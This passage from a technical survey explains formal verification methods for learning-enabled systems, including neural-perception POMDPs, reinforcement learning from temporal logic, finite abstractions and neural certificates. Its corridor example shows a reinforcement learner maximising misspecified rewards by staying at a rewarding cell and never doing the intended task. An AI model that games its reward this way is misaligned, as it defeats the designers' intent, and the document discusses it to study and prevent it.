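| 8×8, 4 obstacles | 1 region | 550,685 | 343.596 | 343.597 | 35 min |

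A parked car earns 1,000 at every step, so with β = 0.8, parking after k moves has a total value of 5,000 × 0.8ᵏ. That is 2,048 for four moves and 343.6 for twelve.

An optimal policy in this sense can still hit an obstacle. When the researchers set the penalty for entering the obstacle in the 4-by-4 task at 1,000, the best policy risked a collision because later rewards made up for it. With a penalty of 5,000, all the paths they generated avoided the obstacle. If cutting through the obstacle on the first move let a car park after two moves instead of four, it would gain 1,152 in parking rewards but lose 800 at the lower penalty or 4,000 at the higher one.

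The car also earns its reward when the network places it in the same cell as the parking spot. If the network gets that cell's boundaries wrong, an optimal policy can still leave the car outside the real spot.

SARSOP, an existing solver for finite POMDPs, was faster on a version of the task that listed every position reachable from the three starting points. But a real car will never start at exactly one of those points. When the researchers shifted them slightly, their own method gave bounds at least as good as SARSOP's, because it updates the whole region around each point. The method was even more robust when it started from a region instead of points.

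The researchers also applied the method to an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system uses nine networks, each with 16 hidden units, and its state consists of three numbers. Runs took between 2 and 40 minutes, and the paths they report avoided the collision zone. The published bounds are up to 1.24 apart, although the stated tolerance is 0.1, so the program may have used a different stopping test than the theorem's. The method could not handle a related system for horizontal manoeuvres, because that system's nonlinear motion turns flat-sided regions into curved ones.

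### A pedestrian who knows everything

Adding a second agent with limited information would require each agent to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. A driver would have to estimate what a pedestrian believes about what the driver believes, and so on. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) uses a one-sided game, in which one agent has only its percepts and the other knows the full state, including those percepts. This avoids the regress because the informed agent can reconstruct the other's belief.

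In the main example, a vehicle approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the roadside. Yan and colleagues trained a ReLU network on PIE, a public data set of pedestrians filmed in traffic. The network takes two successive positions of the pedestrian relative to the vehicle, four numbers in all, and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle uses this classification and its own speed to choose how hard to accelerate or brake, with +3 and −3 as typical options. The pedestrian chooses whether to cross or go back. The vehicle tries to avoid a collision, which has a negative reward, and the pedestrian tries to cause one.

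A strategy that allows for a pedestrian who wants to be hit also allows for one who is merely careless, but it is likely to be extra cautious with everyone else.

The network's preimages show how it classifies its inputs. It generally gives "unlikely" when the second position is no closer to the road than the first, and it is more cautious when it first observes the pedestrian from further away. The boundaries between the three answers are irregular, so the researchers computed them instead of assuming a simple rule.

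HSVI also works here, but it solves a linear program at each belief instead of choosing among actions. The vehicle can't observe the pedestrian's choices, so it updates its belief using an assumed strategy for the pedestrian. The researchers prove that the bounds come within any chosen tolerance of each other if the game has a value, meaning that neither side gains from revealing its strategy second. They assume this because games with infinitely many states may not have a value.

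In a second example, a pursuer chases an evader over a 3-by-3 grid and relies on a network to tell which cell it is in. With a coarsely trained network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged its own position and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited this, and the pursuer did considerably worse than with a more precise network. A designer could use such comparisons to decide how accurate a perception network needs to be for a given task.

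### How far the guarantee reaches

In the pedestrian game, the pedestrian can cross even after the network has output "unlikely", and the vehicle's strategy accounts for this wrong prediction of intention. But the game doesn't model errors in the pedestrian's position, because the network receives the pedestrian's coordinates, which a separate detector would have to extract from the video. The parking network likewise receives the car's true coordinates and turns them into a cell.

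A camera-based localiser would be much harder to model. The observation function gives one percept for each state, but the same spot looks different at noon and at night. The model would need to include the lighting and everything else that affects the image, or treat perception as random. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic perception is a limitation and list random perception as future work. They say they showed that the method is practical for "small systems with realistic neural network components". The networks are real in that the researchers trained them, but they have only two to four inputs, far fewer than an image classifier.

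The guarantee also applies to discounted reward, not to the probability of a crash. With a penalty of 1,000 and β = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen after ten steps counts as −107, and a 10% chance of an immediate crash counts as −100. The researchers chose discounting partly because the undiscounted problem is undecidable even for finite POMDPs, so no algorithm can solve every case. A user who needs a limit on the crash probability has to check the finished policy separately.

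Kwiatkowska's 2025 talk describes two later ways to use these methods while a system is running. One stores the lower bound in advance and solves a single linear program at each step, so the vehicle does not need to keep a complete strategy in memory.

The other plans a robot's route through a crowd and replaces the proof about perception with a statistical guarantee. A learned model predicts where pedestrians will walk, and adaptive conformal prediction sets a safety margin based on the size of the model's recent errors. If 95% of recent predictions were within 0.6 metres, the robot might keep at least that far from each predicted position. A shield blocks moves that would enter the margins, and the planner never has to compute the predictor's preimages. According to the talk, this method gets better results than earlier ones on real pedestrian data.

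## Reinforcement learning from temporal logic requirements

PRISM and the planners for neuro-symbolic systems require the probability that each action leads to each outcome. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without these probabilities. It tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The designer defines the task by choosing the rewards, and can easily choose ones for which the best policy does not perform the intended task.

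### How rewards misstate a task

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of four cells, which are, from left to right, B, an empty cell where it starts, A, and C. It should visit A, then B, and never C. The designer might give it 1 point for every step at A, 5 points for reaching B, which ends the run, and −10 points for C, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying at A forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, whereas leaving for B is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the best policy is to stay at A and never reach B.

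Raising the reward for B to 20 points makes the robot skip A, because going straight to B is then worth 20 and going via A is worth only 1 + 0.81 × 20 = 17.2. A reward that depends only on the robot's position is the same whether the robot visits B before or after A.

In temporal logic, the task is `F (A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C`. Some standard benchmark tasks have even shorter formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole as `G up`, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as `F G up`. (LTL is linear temporal logic, the version without probabilities.) Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add that anyone can check separately whether the finished policy satisfies the formula. The learning algorithm is also given the formula from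 the start, whereas it has to discover rewards by exploring.

### Turning a formula into rewards

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that derives the rewards from the formula. A program first converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the label of each cell the robot enters. For the corridor task, the automaton has four states:

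| State | Meaning | After A | After B | After C | After an empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | A still to visit | q1 | q0 | q3 | q0 |
| q1 | A visited, B still to visit | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| q2 (accepting) | A and then B visited | q2 | q2 | q3 | q2 |
| q3 | C visited, task failed | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 |

A run meets the requirement if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, which here means reaching q2 and staying there. The automaton runs alongside the unknown MDP, and the agent earns a reward, say 1, whenever a step leads to an accepting state. One episode might go like this:

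| Step | Move | Cell | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | B | q0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Empty | q0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | A | q1 | 0 |
| 4 | Left | Empty | q1 | 0 |
| 5 | Left | B | q2 | 1 |
| 6 | Stay | B | q2 | 1 |

The early visit to B brings no reward. The agent chooses each action based on both the cell and the automaton state, so in the empty cell it can learn to go right in q0 and left in q1. The program only has to track the current automaton state, so it never needs to build the full model of 16 combinations.

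Any standard learning algorithm can use these rewards. Q-learning, the algorithm in the theorem, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. After a step to state s′ with reward R, it moves the estimate part of the way towards R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. If all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ = 0.9, step 5 raises the estimate for going left from the empty cell in q1 to 0.5. If the robot makes the same moves in the next episode, step 4 raises the estimate for going left from A to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many episodes, the reward for finishing the task raises the estimates for earlier and earlier moves, back to the start.

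A robot that must visit both A and B infinitely often could collect endless reward by staying at A if every visit to an accepting set were rewarded. The method therefore keeps a list of the accepting sets that the agent has yet to visit, rewards only visits to those, and restores the full list once the agent has visited them all. For a formula such as `F G A`, the automaton's run depends on a guess about when the final stay at A begins. Hasanbeig and colleagues confine such guesses to special jumps and give the agent an extra action for taking them, so the agent chooses when to jump.

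### What the theorem guarantees

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) states that if some policy can satisfy the formula, Q-learning with these rewards converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying it. The theorem assumes that the MDP has finitely many states, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the discount is "properly tuned". It also assumes that the labels are correct, so it does not cover the mistakes of a neural network that has to recognise them from a camera.

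A companion theorem guarantees that the algorithm will find a policy that "satisfies" the formula, but the paper's definition only requires the probability of meeting the formula to be above zero, so a policy that succeeds once in a thousand runs would count.

As the agent learns, the program also estimates the highest probability of satisfying the formula, which the paper calls a certificate. It counts how often each action leads to each outcome and applies value iteration to the states the agent visits. In tests on a grid, the results matched PRISM's. But the calculation uses the action with the highest estimated probability of success, while the agent takes the one with the highest estimated reward, so if the discount is badly tuned, the certificate can describe a better policy than the one the agent follows. The estimate also starts at 1 and is revised downwards, and it can stay at 1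 if the agent can wait safely forever, as in the PRISM example.

The theorem does not extend to continuous states, where Q-learning can't keep a separate estimate for each state. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead train neural networks to predict the estimates, with one network per automaton state. A single network that received the automaton state as a number did badly, apparently because it treated neighbouring numbers as similar situations. They offer only experimental evidence for the continuous-state method.

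### Grids, games and a Mars rover

The table shows the main experiments with finitely many states.

| Task | States | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery 40-by-40 grid | 1,600 | 200 episodes, 400,000 steps | Reached the target by way of a required area |
| Pacman, from a difficult position | Over 80,000 | About 80,000 episodes | Found a stable winning policy |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | Over 700,000 | 10,000 episodes, over a day | Fetched the key and opened the door |

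Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward only for winning, found no stable policy for Pacman. On a smaller grid, the researchers compared their method with an earlier one that uses a different kind of automaton. Their automaton had three states instead of six, which halved the combined model to 75 states. The agent learned the same routes in 50 iterations instead of 600.

DQN, a well-known algorithm that learns from the screen and the score, averaged zero points on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Comparing it with the agent built by Hasanbeig and colleagues is uneven, because they gave theirs a formula about the key, the door and a rolling skull, along with software that located objects on the screen. They also cut the 18 possible actions to the six that had any effect and modelled the skull's regular movement separately. The result shows how much a short formula can help when someone already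 knows how to win the game.

They tested the neural version on a simulated rover, using satellite maps of two Martian canyons. In Melas Chasma, the rover had to visit one group of sites and then another while avoiding high ground. In Coprates Chasma, it had to reach a site without entering a dangerous slope. They measured success rates over 100 trials.

| Method | Melas: samples | Melas: success | Melas: seconds | Coprates: samples | Coprates: success | Coprates: seconds |
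|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 7,168 | 99% | 96 | 2,680 | 98% | 166 |
| Adaptive cells, 0.4 km | 27,886 | 99% | 1,732 | 8,040 | 98% | 3,666 |
| Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 98% | 4 | 25,000 | 97% | 2 |

The neural version needed the fewest samples. Differences of one success in 100 trials mean little. Fitted value iteration trained fastest, but it needs a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action from any position. The adaptive method never succeeded with 2-kilometre cells.

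### Staying safe while learning

The theorem describes the policy at the end of training. To learn that policy, the agent has to try every action in every state repeatedly, including the step from A into C. This exploration is harmless in a video game but not on a real robot.

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) adds "adaptive safe padding" to the method. The agent can see the labels of nearby states and estimates the risk that an action will lead to an unsafe one. It avoids actions that look too risky, and the padding adapts as the agent learns more. Without advance information about labels, the agent could not recognise C until it got there, so it would have no reason to avoid the first visit.

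Early estimates of risk are also unreliable because they are based on few trials. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Bayesian inference. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it after each step. It uses this distribution to approximate the mean and variance of the risk, and then to calculate a bound on its confidence that the risk is below a chosen limit.

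Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent initially considers every level of risk equally likely. After 30 safe trials of an action, its average estimate of the risk is 3.1%, but it can be only 80% confident that the true risk is below the limit. After 100 safe trials, the confidence is 99.4%. Before the first trial, however, the average estimate is 50%, so an agent this cautious would never begin. The designer must supply a more optimistic starting belief, and the safety of the first few steps depends on that belief being right. The paper's bound on confidence is also approximate, so it is weaker than a proof.

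A shield can block unsafe actions during and after training. But Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a policy trained with a shield always needs it, because the agent may never learn to avoid those actions itself.

### Rewards that select the wrong policy

A policy that maximizes rewards generated from a formula may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the requirement is to reach a goal eventually, with a reward of 1 on arrival. A risky route reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. A slow route succeeds with probability 0.05 on each attempt, but the agent can retry until it succeeds, so it is certain to reach the goal eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.9 for the risky route and 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.34, for the slow one, so the agent takes the risky route.

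A discount factor of 0.999 raises the value of the slow route to 0.98 and corrects the choice. But if the chance per attempt is 0.001, the slow route is worth only 0.50 and the agent again chooses the wrong route. Alur and colleagues prove that whatever rewards and fixed discount factor a designer chooses before seeing the transition probabilities, some probabilities make the wrong policy look best, even if the rewards depend on the agent's whole history.

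Using the average reward per step avoids the problem when the requirement is to reach a goal or stay safe, but not when it is to visit a place infinitely often. A route with a 0.9 probability of visiting the place at every step and a 0.1 probability of never visiting it has an expected average of 0.9. A route that is certain to visit the place every tenth step averages only 0.1, although it always meets the requirement.

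Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only when the agent earns a reward, so that slow progress doesn't reduce the return. This handles both examples, but it can still fail. For example, a robot may have to return to A again and again. Under one policy it always makes 20 visits and then breaks down. Under another it keeps returning forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never reaches A. With a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, the first policy earns 88% of the maximum reward and the second earns 80%, so the agent prefers the first. A factor of 0.99 cuts the first policy's share to 18%, but if the breakdown came after 200 visits, the share would be 87%. A suitable factor exists for any finite MDP, but finding it requires knowledge of the environment that the agent is supposed to lack.

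### Why no number of trials is always enough

Yang and colleagues prove a more general limit. An agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p per attempt, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which and can only guess until it reaches the goal or the trap. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 trials if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials is enough for every environment.

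They extend this argument to every LTL formula whose truth can remain undecided after any fixed number of steps. For these formulas, no algorithm can have a probably approximately correct guarantee for all environments, even if it can sample any action in any state. Formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps are learnable. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety and reachability.

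This is consistent with convergence in the limit, which puts no bound on how long learning takes, so an engineer who stops training after a month has no general guarantee about the policy. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

### Ways round the limits

One response is to set a deadline, such as reaching the goal within 100 steps. But a deadline can change which policy is best, as with the fast and slow robot in the PRISM example. Another is to assume more about the environment. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm that Kwiatkowska and Parker helped write, which gives a guarantee if the user knows the smallest transition probability. That is a demanding assumption for a physical system, because its rarest events may never have been recorded.

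*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) replaces this with a measure of how quickly a policy settles into satisfying the formula. The number of samples then grows only polynomially, but learning still takes many samples in environments where progress is slow. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies objectives that avoid the problem. Roughly, these objectives must give nearly the same value to any two histories that agree for long enough. Discounted reward meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" does not, because two histories can agree for a million steps before only one reaches the goal.

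Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, handle full LTL but give no bound on the number of samples needed. They class the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues as having empirical results rather than optimality guarantees for full LTL. Their own method counts visits to accepting states, so that the reward and discount can depend on the number of visits so far. In the example of the robot that breaks down, a designer could give little reward for the first 20 visits. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that their method converges to the best policy in a finite MDP. They also analyse how to choose its parameters from properties of the environment, whereas earlier work often proved only that suitable values exist.

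They also use the automaton to learn more from each step. When the corridor robot moves from the empty cell to B in q0, it receives no reward. But the automaton is known, so the program can calculate that the same move in q1 would have produced a reward, and update the estimate for q1 too. They evaluate the finished policy with PRISM, which computes the probability that this particular policy meets the formula. This avoids the mismatch in the earlier certificate, but PRISM needs the true transition probabilities, so the check works in test environments but not in an unknown one.

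Researchers are still studying the simplest infinite-horizon requirement, reaching a goal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) studies how to guarantee the best policy in the limit, without a bound on the number of samples. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) covers models without end components, which are groups of states where a policy could stay forever.

### Choosing the requirement

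All of these methods take the formula as given, but a small difference in the formula can change which behaviour counts as success. In their grid experiments, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote "visit the first area, then the target" with the extra clause `G (t → G t)`, which requires the robot to stay at the target once it arrives. A robot that reaches the target before the first area has therefore failed permanently, because leaving the target would violate the clause. Under the corridor formula, a robot that visits B early can still succeed. An engineer could easily write either formula without noticing the difference.

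Abate's group has also studied how to tell whether a reward function is close enough to the intended one. Comparing the rewards directly is misleading, because multiplying every reward by 100 does not change the best policy, yet changing a single reward can. Rewarding a robot for entering a room and deducting an equivalent amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves also makes no difference to the best policy. *STARC* (2023) removes such harmless differences, rescales both functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them. This distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward function when the other is correct.

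This lets researchers analyse methods that learn rewards from data, but a designer who could write down the correct reward function would not need to learn one. The distance also applies only to reward functions, and Alur and colleagues showed that a reward function can't always replace a temporal logic formula.

Kwiatkowska's group has worked on learning the formula itself. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) starts from Markov chains labelled good or bad, which might describe the behaviour of different learned policies. The algorithm searches for a short combination of probabilistic formulas that is true of the good examples and false of the bad ones, and tests candidates with probabilistic model checking. Given several corridor policies, it might return `P≥0.9 [ ¬C U B ]`, which an engineer can read and correct.

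That formula leaves out A. If every good policy in the examples visits A first and every bad one runs into C, avoiding C is enough to separate them, so a search for short formulas can succeed without including A. More examples of the same sort would not help. Someone has to supply a policy that goes straight to B and mark it as bad.

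## Replacing continuous dynamics with a finite model

Unlike a reinforcement learner, an engineer who controls a drone or a heating system often has equations for how it behaves, with a random term for gusts or open doors. PRISM can't take continuous equations, so the engineer first has to replace them with a finite model, called an abstraction.

### From a room to a table of probabilities

Suppose a room should stay between 18 and 22 degrees. Every 15 minutes, its temperature moves a fifth of the way towards 20 degrees and then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Abstraction takes four steps:

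1. Divide the range into cells, say four cells one degree wide, and add one state for everything outside the range.
2. Compute the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell.
3. Solve the finite model by value iteration.
4. Carry the result back to the real room, with an allowance for the error. If the model includes a choice of actions, the controller looks up the cell that contains the current temperature and takes the action that the policy picks there.

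The error arises at step 2 because a single cell contains temperatures with different chances of being above 22 degrees at the next step. In this cell, the chance is 0.8% for a room at 21 degrees, 5.5% at 21.5 and 21.2% at 22.

Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry developed the theory of reachability and safety for controlled systems of this kind in 2008. In 2010, Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini gave an algorithm for the partition and a bound on its error. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) automated both in *FAUST²*, a MATLAB tool that can also export the finite model to PRISM.

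FAUST² picks one point in each cell, such as the midpoint, and uses that point's probabilities for the whole cell. In the basic version, the error over N steps is at most N·h·δ·V, where δ is the diameter of the largest cell, V is the volume of the whole range, and h is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the next state's probability density can change with the current state.

For the room, h is about 0.77 and V is 4. Over three steps, one-degree cells give an error bound of 9.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 3,700 cells, and a requirement over six steps takes twice as many. With a bound of 0.01, a result of 0.95 for the finite model would put the true probability between 0.94 and 0.96. FAUST² can use fewer cells by starting with a coarse grid and splitting only the cells with the largest errors.

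### Keeping the error inside the model

Another option is to record the whole range of probabilities for each cell, which turns the finite model into an interval MDP. The true probabilities can be any numbers that fall within the ranges and add up to 1. The cell from 21 to 22 degrees would get an interval of 0.8% to 21.2% for overheating.

If a plan needs two steps in a row to succeed, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the plan's chance of success is at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The lower bound is guaranteed even if the true probability differs between the two steps.

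When an action has several possible outcomes, their probabilities must add up to 1, so the bounds on each outcome also limit the others. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.5 to 0.8, to the start of that two-step plan with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and to a crash with probability 0.05 to 0.2. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.15 of this goes to the crash, raising its probability to the maximum of 0.2, and the other 0.2 goes to the two-step plan, raising its probability to 0.3. The guaranteed chance of success is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.65. Value iteration for interval MDPs repeats this calculation for every state and action and keeps the action with the best worst case.

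Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate (2019) built this method into *StocHy*, a C++ tool that also includes a faster version of FAUST². They tested both methods on a room whose temperature and carbon dioxide level had to stay within limits for 45 minutes, or three steps.

| Cells | FAUST², original | FAUST² method in StocHy | Error of FAUST² method | Intervals in StocHy | Error of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
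| 576 | 187 s | 51 s | 1 | 87 s | 0.236 |
| 2,304 | 2,633 s | 166 s | 1 | 1,553 s | 0.121 |
| 4,225 | 10,023 s | 3,314 s | 0.900 | 4,855 s | 0.089 |

An error of 1 means the true probability could be anything, so only the intervals gave useful answers. Going from 576 to 2,304 cells halved their error but took 18 times as long to compute. The intervals also work for requirements with no deadline, which the FAUST² method can't handle because its error grows with every step.

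StocHy built a model with 12 continuous variables in nearly six hours, using only 8,190 states, with a reported error of about 0.00000005. Each variable shrinks by 20% per step and receives Gaussian noise, and all of them must stay between −1 and 1 forever. Cauchi and colleagues attribute the small error partly to the shrinking. But the noise will eventually push some variable out of range, so the true probability of meeting the requirement is zero. The test shows that StocHy can build a 12-dimensional model, but it doesn't show that a grid this coarse, with about two cells per variable, would give a useful answer over a finite period such as the next hour.

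### When nobody knows the noise

StocHy needs the exact distribution of the noise, which engineers rarely have for disturbances such as turbulence. Badings, Romao, Abate, Parker and colleagues (2023) replaced the distribution with noise samples in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*.

They first define actions whose outcome doesn't depend on where in a cell the system starts. Each action in their finite model means "aim for the centre of a certain cell", and it is available only if the controller could reach that point, without noise, from everywhere in the current cell. For example, a drone might move along a line divided into cells one metre wide, travelling up to 1.5 metres per step. From anywhere between 0 and 1 it can aim for 1.5, but it can't always reach 2.5, so the model leaves that action out. If it aims for 1.5, it ends up there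 plus any displacement from the wind, wherever in the cell it started. The transition probabilities are therefore the same for the whole cell, and no error builds up over time.

The program uses the same sampled gusts for every action. It shifts them to the action's target point and counts how many land in each cell. If all N samples land in the target cell, the lower bound p on the probability of landing there solves pᴺ = β/(2N), where β is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With β = 0.01, p is 0.906 for 100 samples and 0.988 for 1,000. For a plan of ten such moves, the larger sample raises the guaranteed chance of success from 0.37 to 0.89.

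PRISM then computes the policy with the best worst-case guarantee. If that guarantee falls short of the target but the best case does not, the program collects more samples and tries again. If even the best case falls short, more samples won't help on that grid.

The table shows one round for each test system. The times leave out the initial setup, which took up to half an hour.

| System | Variables | Cells | Samples | Transitions | Time |
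|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heated room | 2 | 380 | 12,800 | 76,000 | 9 s |
| Two heated rooms | 4 | 35,721 | 12,800 | 218 million | 39 min |
| Drone in turbulence | 6 | 25,515 | 3,200 | 24 million | 5 min |
| Satellite docking | 6 | 158,125 | 3,200 | 339 million | 41 min |

On a one-room problem, StocHy took 45 minutes to build its model, while the new method took about seven seconds and gave similar guarantees. In the drone problem, a drone had to reach a goal among obstacles with probability at least 0.75, and 3,200 samples were enough to establish that the controller met this requirement. The controller steered the drone along a short, narrow path in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence.

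Badings and colleagues also tried using the observed frequencies directly, without intervals. In 10,000 simulated flights, the drone then succeeded much less often than PRISM had predicted. With intervals, it succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

For the satellite, the guaranteed success rate was 0.56, and the simulated rate was 0.74. With 20,000 samples, the model grew to 560 million transitions and exceeded the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. Merging states with similar chances of success, and giving each merged state the lowest of those chances, allowed the program to finish.

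### What the sampled guarantee leaves open

A controller's guarantee depends on all the intervals being correct. The satellite model has about 6.4 million different intervals, so for 95% confidence overall, Badings and colleagues allowed each one a failure probability of about eight in a billion. For the drone and the heated rooms, they allowed 1% per interval. The drone model has more than 25,000 intervals, so the allowed failure probabilities add up to far more than 1, and the theorem gives no overall confidence for the drone run. A stricter setting would probably have widened the intervals only slightly. When all 12,800 samples land in one cell, going from 1% to the satellite's setting reduces the lower bound only from 0.9988 to 0.9978.

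The treatment of rare gusts is a more serious gap. If no sample lands in a cell, the method sets the probability of landing there to zero. The researchers' formula would allow a probability of up to 9.4% after 100 samples, or 0.12% after 12,800. If that cell contains an obstacle, the model leaves out the risk of hitting it.

The method also assumes that the distribution of gusts never changes and that gusts are independent from one step to the next, though a real gust may last several steps. The equations must be linear, and their parameters, such as the drone's mass, must be known exactly. Badings and colleagues cite follow-up work that allows for imprecisely known parameters.

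### A small network in place of the equations

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) handles nonlinear equations differently, replacing them with a small ReLU network and a proved bound on the difference between the network and the equations. The systems have bounded disturbances instead of random noise, so the method proves that a system is safe, rather than that it is safe with some probability.

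For example, water drains from a tank at a rate that depends on the square root of its depth x. For depths between 0 and 1, no straight line stays closer to √x than 0.125 throughout. One ReLU halves this error, because

2x + 0.0625 − (4/3)·ReLU(x − 0.25)

is always within 0.0625 of √x. The abstraction uses this function and adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0625. Every path of the real system is then also a path of the abstraction, so if no path of the abstraction reaches a bad state, the real system can't reach one either. The reverse does not hold, because the disturbance may allow paths that the real system never takes.

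The program trains such a network on sample points, then uses a solver to search for points where the error exceeds the bound and adds any it finds to the training data. The finished network divides the space into regions with linear equations, so training determines both the shapes of the regions and the equations inside them. SpaceEx, an existing tool for systems that switch between linear rules, then calculates which states the system can reach. For a steam governor, the network's 12 units could have 4,096 on-off patterns, but only 29 regions occurred.

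Abate and colleagues compared the method with Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems.

| Model | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | Failed after 1,034 s | 308 s |
| Water tank | No result | 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | No result | 19 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | No result | 59 s |

The neural method can handle a wider range of systems than Flow*, though Flow* was much faster on the first two systems. Flow* relies on derivatives, and the slope of a function like √x becomes infinite at zero. The neural method needs only a bound on the function itself.

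However, the models were small, and checking the error bound took the most time. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) added simpler networks, with constant motion in each region, and more precise nonlinear ones. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses linear relaxation to make the check faster, and splits the domain into parts that computers can check in parallel.

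### Slow to build or too large

Newer tools also make better use of hardware. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from an annual comparison of tools for stochastic systems, describes IntervalMDP.jl, which can solve interval MDPs on graphics processors. The report's benchmark table has no StocHy results after 2020.

Faster hardware has not removed the trade-off between an abstraction's size and the time needed to build it. In December 2025, Abate wrote that the best algorithms either build small abstractions slowly or build large ones more quickly, and that engineers should use abstraction "only when appropriate". The difficulty arises because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Edwards (2024) explains in *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*. With 20 cells per variable, a system with two variables needs 400 cells, one with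 six needs 64 million, and one with twelve needs about four quadrillion. The satellite model needed only 158,125 cells because four of its six variables were divided into just five cells each.

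## Neural certificates for controllers in random environments

A proof certificate is a function over the system's states, so it needs no grid. Its conditions can be checked one state at a time, without computing the system's long-term trajectory. Edwards explains that showing one function is negative everywhere is easier than solving a nonlinear system.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Take a weight on a spring with friction. Let p be its distance from the rest position and v its velocity, and suppose p changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −p − v. The weight swings back and forth and gradually comes to rest. A Lyapunov function V can prove this. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, list its conditions:

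- V is zero at the rest state.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V falls along the system's motion at every other state.

The function V = p² + pv + v² meets the last condition, because it changes at the rate −(p² + pv + v²), which is negative everywhere except at p = v = 0. The pv term is needed. Without it, V would be proportional to the energy, the natural first candidate from physics. Friction drains energy only while the weight is moving, so p² + v² falls at the rate 2v², which is zero at the far end of each swing, where the weight stops for an instant.

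A barrier function B proves safety if it is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero, because then no path from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. Suppose someone pulls the weight out by at most 1 and lets go, and a distance of 1.2 or more is unsafe. Let B = p² + pv + v² − 1.04. At the start v is zero, so B is at most −0.04. At a distance of 1.2 or more, p² + pv + v² is at least 1.08 at any velocity, so B is at least 0.04. B also decreases wherever it is zero, so the weight never swings out to 1.2.

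Certificates for reach-avoid requirements must fall at some minimum rate until the system reaches its goal, which also limits how long the system can take to get there. If the certificate's value starts at zero, cannot go below −10 and falls by at least 2 per second, the system arrives within five seconds. Edwards and colleagues warn that even with such a certificate, the system may later leave the goal and enter the unsafe set, so they define stronger certificates for systems that must stay in the goal.

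### A learner that may be wrong

Engineers used to find Lyapunov functions by hand, which takes ingenuity. Abate's group automates the search with the loop that also trains its neural abstractions, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A learner samples some states and trains a small neural network to meet the conditions there.
2. A solver takes the network and the system's equations as formulas and searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
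3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the learner trains again.
4. If it proves that there is none, the network is a certificate. The loop also stops when it runs out of time.

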